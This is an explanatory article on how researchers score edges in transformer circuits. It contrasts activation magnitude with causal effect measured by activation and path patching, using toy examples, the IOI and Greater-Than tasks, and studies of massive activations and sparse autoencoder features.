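# Activation magnitude versus causal effect as measures of edge importance in neural network circuits

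## Circuits, edges and what it means to score an edge

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a neural network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. For language models, this usually means taking one narrow behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and looking for the small part of the model responsible for it. Researchers call that part a circuit.

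To find a circuit, researchers give each connection inside the model an importance score and keep the connections that score best. The score can measure either how large the signal on a connection is or how much the model's output changes when someone replaces that signal. These two measures can select different connections, which leads to different explanations of the model.

### The transformer as a graph

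Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

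Each head and each MLP adds its output vector to a running total, which later heads and MLPs take as input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The paper also shows that the heads within a layer work independently, so the layer's output is the sum of their outputs.

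This makes it possible to write down the input of any head or MLP, call it v, as a list of contributions:

input to v = y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ

Here y₀ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the heads and MLPs before v. Each head or MLP is a node. Each term in the sum is an edge, a connection that carries one node's output into a later node's input. Since every node adds to the same stream, each has an edge to every node in later layers.

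Suppose a model has three nodes, A, B and C, in successive layers. The input to B is y₀ + y_A, and the input to C is y₀ + y_A + y_B. The vector y_A appears in both sums, so the edges A→B and A→C carry the same vector. A researcher can still treat them separately by changing y_A in C's sum and leaving it alone in B's. An ordinary transformer can't do this directly, because it stores only the total. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, rebuilt the model so that it keeps a list of all earlier outputs and adds them up afresh for each node, which costs extra memory. (There is one complication: a node rescales its input before using it, a step called layer normalisation, so how much one term counts depends a little on the others.)

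Much of the research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and one MLP each, or 156 nodes. It has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The number is this high partly because each head computes a query, a key and a value from its input, and researchers usually count a separate edge from each earlier node to each of the three. The query and key together determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value determines what information it takes. A head in the first layer has only the embedding before it, so it has 3 incoming edges. A head in the last layer has 144 sources and therefore 432. In total, the heads have 31,320 incoming edges, the MLPs have 1,014, and the final step that produces the logits has 157.

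The number of edges depends on how finely one divides the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each head and MLP at each token position as a separate node, which gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges on a typical prompt from the name task described below. Larger models have more edges even when nodes are not split by position. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code.

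### Two tasks

Asking which edges matter only makes sense for some particular behaviour. Two simple ones come up again and again in this literature.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". The rule is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. This was a useful test case because the model learned it from ordinary text, without being trained specifically on the task.

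Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the other task, Greater-Than, in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1812 to the year 18", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 12, since a war can't end before it starts.

Researchers measure how well the model does with a single number computed from its output, called the metric. For IOI this is usually the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The table below uses made-up logits.

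| Prompt | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally gave a drink to" | 14.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 |

A logit difference of 4 means that the model gives "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John", because the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits. The difference doesn't change when something raises both logits equally, such as a part of the model that detects that a name should come next. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

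Greater-Than has many right answers, so its metric is a probability difference. For the 1812 prompt, this is the total probability of 13 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 12. If those totals were 0.90 and 0.08, the metric would be 0.82, close to the 0.817 average that Hanna and colleagues found for GPT-2 small on their year prompts.

The choice of metric affects measured importance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in which the last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when the metric was probability than when it was logit difference.

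The second row of the table is a corrupted prompt, a copy of the clean prompt with a small edit that changes the answer. With "Sally" as the giver, neither "John" nor "Mary" is repeated, so little in the prompt favours one over the other. For Greater-Than, the usual corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to 01. The model then favours almost any later year, including 02 to 12, which are wrong for the 1812 prompt. In both cases most of the sentence stays the same, so a difference between the two runs mostly reflects the information the task needs.

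There is usually more than one reasonable way to corrupt a prompt. Instead of bringing in Sally, one could make Mary the giver, so that the right answer becomes "John". The logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John", would then fall to around −4 instead of 0.5. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If the edit swaps one name for a random one, for instance, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name.

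Good pairs can also be hard to build. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that building them is feasible for templated tasks like IOI and Greater-Than but much harder for natural text and behaviours with several steps. This is probably a large part of why the same two tasks keep appearing, and a reason to be careful about generalising from them.

### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's nodes and edges that researchers say carries out a given task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, and then test nodes and edges to remove as many as they can. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges for the Greater-Than task.

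ACDC removes edges one at a time. A simpler method, used by Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, is to score all the edges first and keep the top k, where the researcher chooses k. The result depends on whether edges are ranked by the score itself or by its absolute value. Some edges push the model away from the right answer, and Hanna and colleagues use absolute values so that these stay in the circuit too. The top k edges also may not connect. If the circuit includes an edge out of a node but none into it, that node has no task information to pass on, so Hanna and colleagues delete such nodes.

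Nothing in this recipe guarantees that the k best edges can do the task together, since each one got its score separately. Researchers therefore test the finished circuit for faithfulness, or how closely the model's behaviour survives when they replace everything outside the circuit. They run the model on the clean prompt. In each node's input sum they leave the circuit's edges alone and overwrite all the other terms, for example with the vectors that those edges carried on the corrupted prompt. Then they read off the metric. Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

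f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

where m is the metric. Continuing with the made-up numbers, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0. If the replacements come from the corrupted prompt, keeping no edges at all is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, which gives 0.5. Suppose a circuit of 300 edges reaches 3.3. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the gap.

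A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than keeping nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that work against the right answer. For example, a logit difference of 4.7 would give f = 1.2. Such a circuit does the task better than the model but is a worse description of it. This is a practical concern because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that reliably lower the logit of the right name.

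Not everyone uses this exact formula. Wang and colleagues directly compared the circuit's logit difference with the full model's. Their IOI circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of the model's performance. For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues found that their circuit had a probability difference of 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the whole model. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model clean, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, which suggests that the rest of the model couldn't do the task without the circuit.

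A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps edges or whole nodes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models of different sizes. They tested the circuits once with only the selected edges and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. The looser test raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Because a circuit can do well on this test thanks to edges that nobody selected, the test is a poor way to judge the edge scores.

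The same study gives a reason to say "a circuit" for a task rather than "the circuit". Bayat Makou and colleagues got different sets of edges when they varied how common the tokens in the prompts were, and even when they repeated the extraction under the same conditions. Yet circuits from one condition mostly worked in the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So a high faithfulness score shows that a set of edges is enough for the task under the conditions of the test, but not that it is the only such set.

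### Large signals and signals that matter

We have taken the scores as given so far, but we still need to decide whether they should measure the size of an edge's signal or how much the output would change without the edge.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide interpretability methods along much the same line, into those that observe a network without changing it and those that intervene on it. The most basic observational score is activation magnitude, the size of the vector on the edge:

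size of edge u→v = ‖y_u‖

The double bars stand for the vector's length. A researcher can compute this from one ordinary run of the model, with no metric and no second prompt. The interventional score is the edge's causal effect:

effect of edge u→v = m(clean run with r in place of y_u in v's input) − m(clean run)

Measuring an edge's causal effect takes more work, because the researcher has to replace the edge's activation with a vector r, run the rest of the model again, and see how far the metric moves. When r comes from a run on another prompt, the technique is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some of a model's activations with saved ones from a different input. If the logit difference drops from 4.0 to 2.5, the edge has an effect of −1.5. If it stays at 4.0, the effect is zero, however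 large y_u was.

A faithfulness test also works by replacing signals and reading the metric, so an edge's causal effect is much closer than its size to what the finished circuit will be tested on. But the effect, unlike the size, depends on a replacement value, r. The input to v is a sum, so removing y_u means putting another vector in its place, and even deleting the term amounts to choosing a vector of zeros. Researchers can instead use an average over many prompts, the vector from the corrupted prompt, or a constant found by optimisation. Each choice compares the model with a different alternative, and the same edge can have a large effect under one and almost none under another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make the corresponding point about whole circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the replacement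 used to test it. Anyone who reports that an edge matters because of its effect therefore also has to state which replacement value they used.

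## Scoring edges by activation size, and why it misleads

Scoring edges by size doesn't require choosing a replacement value, because the researcher only sorts the edges by the size of their vectors. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this approach magnitude analysis. The size can be the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), its largest entry, or how often a component is active over a set of texts. None of these measures requires extra training or a backward pass through the network, so they take little compute even for large models.

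All the edges that leave a node carry the same vector, so scoring them by its length gives them all the same score. In practice, this ranks nodes rather than edges. The first MLP in GPT-2 small, for example, has 408 outgoing edges, six times as many as ACDC kept for the whole Greater-Than circuit, and a ranking by length can't separate them.

### Three edges into one reader

Other problems show up even when every edge comes from a different node. Suppose that three edges, A, B and C, enter the same later node, the reader. Each edge carries a vector with two entries. The reader adds the three vectors to get s = (s₁, s₂) and then computes

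M = 0.1 s₁ + 2 s₂

which serves as the metric. The table gives invented values for a clean and a corrupted prompt. The effect is the change in M when the edge's corrupted vector takes the place of its clean one.

| Edge | Clean vector | Corrupted vector | Size (clean) | Adds to M (clean) | Adds to M (corrupted) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50, 0) | (50, 0) | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 2 | 4 | −4 | −8 |
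| C | (20, −1) | (−20, 1) | 20.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (70, 1) | (30, −1) | | 9 | 1 | |

The edges rank A, C, B by activation size. But M falls from 9 to 1 between the two prompts, and B accounts for the entire fall. A circuit with only the two largest edges, A and C, would explain none of that difference.

A more careful version scores each edge by the length of the difference between its clean and corrupted vectors. Zhang and colleagues list this as a magnitude method too, mostly for comparing whole layers. This score is correctly 0 for A. But it is about 40 for C and 4 for B, so C still ranks first even though it has no effect on M.

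### Attention weights

An ordinary run of the model also produces attention weights. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1 and set the proportions in which the head mixes information from those positions. A weight of 0.6 on "Mary" does not necessarily mean that "Mary" supplies 60% of what the head does.

The trouble is that the weight is only half of the calculation. What a head h adds from position j is

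αⱼ · fʰ(xⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and fʰ is the head's own transformation of that vector. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on "Mary". If the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Mary" contributes one of length 0.5. For this reason, Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, classify heads by these weighted vectors and not by the weights alone.

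Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, found that about two-thirds of the attention in Llama-3-8B went to the first token. A ranking by attention weight would therefore put the same uninformative connection near the top for almost any prompt.

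Li also tested whether properties of a head's attention matrix predict how much ablating the head (removing its output) damages the model's performance. The properties included the weight on the first token, how evenly the head spreads its weights, and several matrix norms. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B, they explained almost none of the variation between heads and did worse than chance at picking out the five most critical ones. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to the rest of the model, which its attention matrix doesn't describe. The samples were small (8 to 32 sequences) and the test covered whole heads rather than edges, but the failure was consistent across the three models.

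### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita developed a more sophisticated score that still uses no intervention. It measures what share of a sum each term supplies.

Ferrando and Voita's graph differs slightly from the one described so far. Each node is one token's vector after a given attention layer or MLP. Each edge is one of the terms that add up to that vector: the vector carried up unchanged from below, the MLP's output, or the contribution αⱼ · fʰ(xⱼ) of one head from one position. To write the vector as an exact sum, they treat the attention weights and the scaling in layer normalisation as constants for the given prompt.

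If y = z₁ + … + zₘ, the importance of the term zⱼ is

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(−‖zⱼ − y‖₁ + ‖y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The subscript 1 marks the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A term scores well if it lies close to the total. If an entry of the term has the same sign as the matching entry of the total and is no larger, its full size is added to the score. If it is larger, the part up to the total's entry is added and the excess is subtracted. If it has the opposite sign, its full size is subtracted. The maximum turns negative results into 0, and the division makes the importances add up to 1.

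The search for a circuit then runs from the top of the model to the bottom:

1. Start from the final vector at the last position, from which the model computes its logits.
2. Compute the importance of every term in that vector's sum, and keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold τ.
3. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of those edges and repeat, until there are no nodes left to examine.

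Ferrando and Voita drew the graph for an IOI prompt in GPT-2 small with τ = 0.04. Each test is local, comparing a term only with the other terms in the same sum. It doesn't account for how much that sum matters further up, except that the search must have reached it.

In the three-edge example, the total on the clean prompt is (70, 1), with an L1 norm of 71. Edge A is 21 away from the total, so its proximity is 50. Edge C is 52 away, which gives 19, and edge B is 71 away, which gives 0. The importances are 0.72 for A, 0.28 for C and 0 for B, so every threshold drops the one edge that explains the change in M. B scores zero because it raises the second entry to 2 and C lowers it back to 1, so B overshoots the total's second entry by 1, which is as far off as if it had contributed nothing.

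Comparing the method's results on the two prompts, as Ferrando and Voita also do, doesn't help here. On the corrupted prompt, A gets an importance of 1, and B and C get 0. The comparison shows a change for A and C and none for B.

An exact zero is less likely with real vectors, which have hundreds of entries, but the problem doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. The formula uses only the terms and their total. It doesn't include the reader's weights, so it can't account for the second entry counting twenty times as much as the first.

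### Large signals that never change

Edge A is the largest of the three edges and is the same on both prompts. Real language models contain extreme versions of it. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream are enormous compared with the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in that layer's output for a short sentence were enormous. They appeared in two fixed entries of the vector, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

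These numbers hardly vary with the text. Over 100 long sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical small activation averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun, Chen and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, once with zeros and once with their average values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a much wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, with results from Sun, Chen and colleagues in the first two rows and from Owen and colleagues in the rest. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model does about as well as guessing evenly among five tokens at each step.

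| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The last column shows that the exact values carry almost no information about the text, since a constant works just as well. The middle column shows that LLaMA2 and Mistral rely on that constant, because their performance collapses without it. Removing it at this layer barely affects GPT-2 and OPT, even though their activations are also massive. Owen and colleagues could not find a clear way to predict which models rely on it.

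Edge A behaves like the activations in LLaMA2. Setting it to zero lowers M from 9 to 4, but setting it to its mean, (50, 0), leaves M unchanged. Whether A matters therefore depends on which value replaces it, and can't be determined from its size.

Some evidence supports using size. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing the same number of random ones. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the six largest cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, compared with 40.6% for six random ones. So zeroing the largest activations can do the most damage, but the rows for GPT-2 and OPT show that this isn't always the case.

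The result also depends on how much one replaces. Li held the three largest dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream at zero or at their median after every layer, and the model's loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3, a roughly 90-fold increase in perplexity. Doing the same to three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. This intervention is much more extensive than the one in the table because it overwrites whole dimensions throughout the model, so it probably also removes useful information that they carry at other tokens.

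Models have huge, constant activations partly because attention sinks depend on them. When Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) deleted the output of the MLP that creates these activations, at the first token only, the sinks disappeared (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*). *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that the massive activations give the first token a nearly identical vector in every text, which heads can use as a default place to put attention they don't need elsewhere.

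Ranking edges by size puts those from one or two early MLPs at the top of the list. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in the Llama and Qwen models to these MLPs, and every edge that leaves them carries the same huge vector at the first token. In GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues report, massive activations occur only at the first token, where patching has no effect on the IOI task. The clean and corrupted IOI prompts both begin with "When", and a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. Everything at the first position is therefore identical in the two runs, so swapping it has an effect of exactly zero, and the largest signals in the model can't explain why it answers "Mary".

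### Direction, scale and cancellation

A signal can vary a great deal and still have no effect, as edge C does. Its first entry moves from 20 to −20, but the reader's weights are (0.1, 2), and 0.1 × 20 − 2 × 1 = 0. In geometric terms, C is at right angles to the reader's weights. The contribution of any vector z to M is

w · z = ‖w‖ ‖z‖ cos θ

where w is the reader's weight vector and θ is the angle between the two. Size captures only ‖z‖. Edge B is short but points almost straight along w, so each unit of its length adds 2 to M. Each unit of A's length adds 0.1.

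In a real transformer, each head reads from only a small part of the residual stream. Residual stream vectors in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, while each head's query, key and value have only 64, so the linear map that produces each of them sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. A long vector could lie entirely in that subspace for one head and be very useful to another, even though its length is the same on both edges.

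Scale creates a separate problem when the edges enter different layers. Every layer adds something to the residual stream, so the stream tends to get longer with depth, and late nodes tend to write longer vectors than early ones. Before a node uses the stream, however, layer normalisation rescales it. In the version that Llama models use,

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where h is the stream at one token and d is its number of entries. Only the direction of h survives. A vector of length 10 in a stream of length 50 therefore counts for as much as a vector of length 40 in a stream of length 200. A ranking by raw length puts the second far ahead of the first, which biases the circuit towards late edges.

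Dividing by the length of the stream fixes this, and Information Flow Routes does something similar by using shares. But one huge term can then make every other score tiny. Ferrando and Voita found that at the first full stop in a text, nearly all of Llama 2's heads and MLPs had importances close to zero through most of the layers. This is one of the places where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the same model. Those activations are probably the reason, since ordinary contributions are very small next to a value in the thousands. The low shares are fair in this case, because normalisation shrinks those contributions in the same way before any later node receives them.

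Normalisation also means that making a huge activation even larger has little further effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, varying one setting at a time. The baseline model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Turning off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the activation to 12,275 and the perplexity to 10.4. Adding a second normalisation step at the output of each block cut the activation to 520 and improved perplexity slightly, to 9.8. Across these models, the largest activation varied by a factor of more than 20 while perplexity stayed about the same.

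Finally, large terms can cancel each other. The massive activations vanish near the end of the network because a few late layers add matching values with the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count each attention layer and each MLP as one block, which gives Llama 2 7B 64 blocks. The massive activations enter at block 4 and disappear at block 62. Both blocks contribute very long vectors to the final step that computes the logits, so both would rank near the top by length, even though the two vectors nearly cancel in the entries that hold the massive activations.

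Information Flow Routes handles cancellation better than raw length does. For example, the one-entry terms 1,000, −1,000 and 3 sum to 3. The first two are so far from that sum that they get an importance of 0, and the third gets 1. These scores are not obviously right, because removing only the 1,000 changes the sum to −997, and removing only the −1,000 has a similarly large effect. Cancellation therefore also causes trouble for causal scores that change one edge at a time.

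### Features in sparse autoencoders

Some researchers look for circuits among finer units than heads and MLPs, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small, separate network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of many fixed directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is a feature, and people usually label it by reading the text that activates it most strongly. A feature's strength is a single number, which makes it an obvious candidate for an importance score. Zhang and colleagues describe one project that found "reasoning" features by how often and how strongly they activated around words like "Wait" and "Therefore".

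Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested whether the most active features are the ones that produce the answer. They used an SAE on the ninth layer of Gemma 2 9B and a set of reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly. For each question they ranked the features twice, once by average activation and once by each activation multiplied by its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation changes. They then set the top features to zero and counted how many answers still matched exactly.

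| Features removed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |

When Shu and colleagues removed the ten most active features, the model lost 8% of its answers, compared with almost half when they removed the ten with the highest gradient scores. The test somewhat favours the gradient score because they derive it as an approximation to setting a feature to zero, which is what the test does. When they removed the bottom ten features from either ranking, the model kept about 98% of its answers. Features with low activation were therefore mostly safe to discard, but high activation was a poor guide to which of the others mattered.

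*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines the question for steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. It gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction would promote if applied directly to the output. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") raises the probability of the listed tokens.

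In two Gemma 2 models, features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 produced fluent sentences about hair.

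When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score above 0.9, the average number of concept-related words in the steered text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, features picked only for how well their activations correlate with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it.

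The steering results don't carry over directly to circuits. A feature with a low output score does little to promote its own listed tokens, but it can still have other effects. The "primary" feature clearly had one, since the model went on to write about schools. Early features, which a circuit is supposed to include, often work through later ones. Arad and colleagues show that the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output.

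### The case for scoring without intervention

The best argument for these scores is that they are fast and work on any text. Ferrando and Voita report that their method found the IOI routes in GPT-2 small in 5 seconds, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC on a batch of 50 examples. That is about 100 times faster, although the comparison uses ACDC's published time rather than a new timing on the same machine. Gradient estimates are also much faster than ACDC, so speed is a weaker argument for these scores than the comparison suggests.

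The routes consisted largely of heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already found by patching. This is a good sign, because the method had no access to a corrupted prompt or to the logit difference. On this task, the heads that affect the choice between "Mary" and "John" also supply a noticeable share of the vectors they write to. But Ferrando and Voita show the overlap in a plot without giving a count. They also compare heads rather than edges, and a head counts as part of the routes if even one of its edges passes the threshold. We can't tell from this whether the method found the right edges, or whether the model could still do the task with only those edges. Answering the second question requires a faithfulness test, which Mueller and colleagues later ran on the method as part of their benchmark.

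A more lasting advantage is that the method doesn't need a corrupted prompt. Ferrando and Voita could run it on Llama 2 7B with 1,000 ordinary web sentences, for which nobody had built matched pairs. They found heads that mostly pass on information from the previous token, and others that join the pieces of a split word. Some heads with very low importance on web text were among the most important for addition. The method also avoids a known weakness of interventions. When a researcher removes one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate, which makes the measured effect too small. Finally, the method's results don't depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, whereas Ferrando and Voita show that patching results do on the Greater-Than task.

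The routes for IOI also included several heads that aren't in the patching circuit and were active on nearly every prompt. These heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for prompts with three different names, because the heads were just as active on those prompts. Patching from such a prompt leaves them out for the same reason. This helps when explaining why the model picks one name over the other, but it is a limitation if the goal is to list everything the model uses to complete the sentence.

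The routes can't show whether the model needs these heads. A head that always supplies a large share of a sum might be essential on both prompts, or it might be like the massive activations in OPT, which are always present but which the model can do without. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, probably one that replaces the head's output with zero or a mean, since substituting its output from a matched prompt would change almost nothing.

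Both recent guides to these methods recommend size as a first step. Zhang and colleagues call it a "first-pass" screen for narrowing down candidates before a causal test. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments, gives much the same advice in the system's library of methods and adds that the rankings are only correlational. Screening by size is sensible when a model has millions of edges and the researcher can't test them all. But the causal test corrects only one of the two kinds of mistakes a screen makes. It will reject A and C, which passed the screen because they were large, but it will never be run on B, which the screen removed for being small. Anyone who screens by size should therefore set a loose threshold and also test a random sample of the edges below it, to find out how often a small signal has a large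 effect.

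## Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching is the standard causal test of an edge. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and record the metric.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, record the metric and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved in the second run. Let the model recompute everything that depends on it, and record the metric once more.

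The effect is the metric in the third run minus the metric in the first. In the three-edge example, the effect is −8 for B and 0 for both A and C.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for people outside the field, uses two landmarks to illustrate the same test. A researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. In practice, researchers repeat this for every layer and token position, over many pairs of prompts.

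Patching with a different second prompt would locate something else. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would locate the part that selects which fact to recall.

### Two directions

The procedure also works in reverse, by patching clean activations into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the usual direction, corrupted into clean, noising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

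Both directions of patching give the same result for the three edges. Putting B's clean vector into the corrupted run raises M from 1 to 9, and doing the same with A or C leaves it at 1. The directions match because the reader only adds its inputs and multiplies them by fixed weights. With a nonlinear reader, they can give different results.

Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

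| Activation patched | Does noising it destroy the behaviour? | Does denoising it restore the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| Embedding of "Peace" | Yes | No |
| Output of the head | Yes | No |
| Output of the neuron | Yes | Yes |

Restoring the head's output doesn't help, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output is enough, but only because the saved value comes from a run in which the head and both embeddings were clean. So a successful denoising test shows that everything the task needs from earlier layers passes through the patched part, not that this part does the whole task. A successful noising test shows that the part belongs to the circuit for this pair of prompts.

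### Nodes, edges and paths

Researchers also have to decide how far the change may spread. Suppose a node called the sender outputs x, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The sender adds 3x to the metric directly, and a second node, the relay, reads x and adds −2x. The metric is therefore 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows what happens when the clean x is put back in different places in the corrupted run.

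| Where the clean x goes | Direct term | Relay's term | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere (patching the node) | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only to the output (patching the direct path) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only to the relay (patching the path through it) | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Patching the node gives an effect of 1, which makes the sender look like a minor contributor. Path patching separates this into two larger effects that mostly cancel. If the relay added −3x, patching the node would give an effect of zero.

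*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) gives the standard names for these quantities. The total effect is the change in the model's output when a node's output is replaced and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when the node's output is replaced but all other nodes keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change when the node keeps its original value but the nodes after it take the values they would have had after the replacement. Here the total effect is 1, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is −2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the example, unlike real models, is linear.

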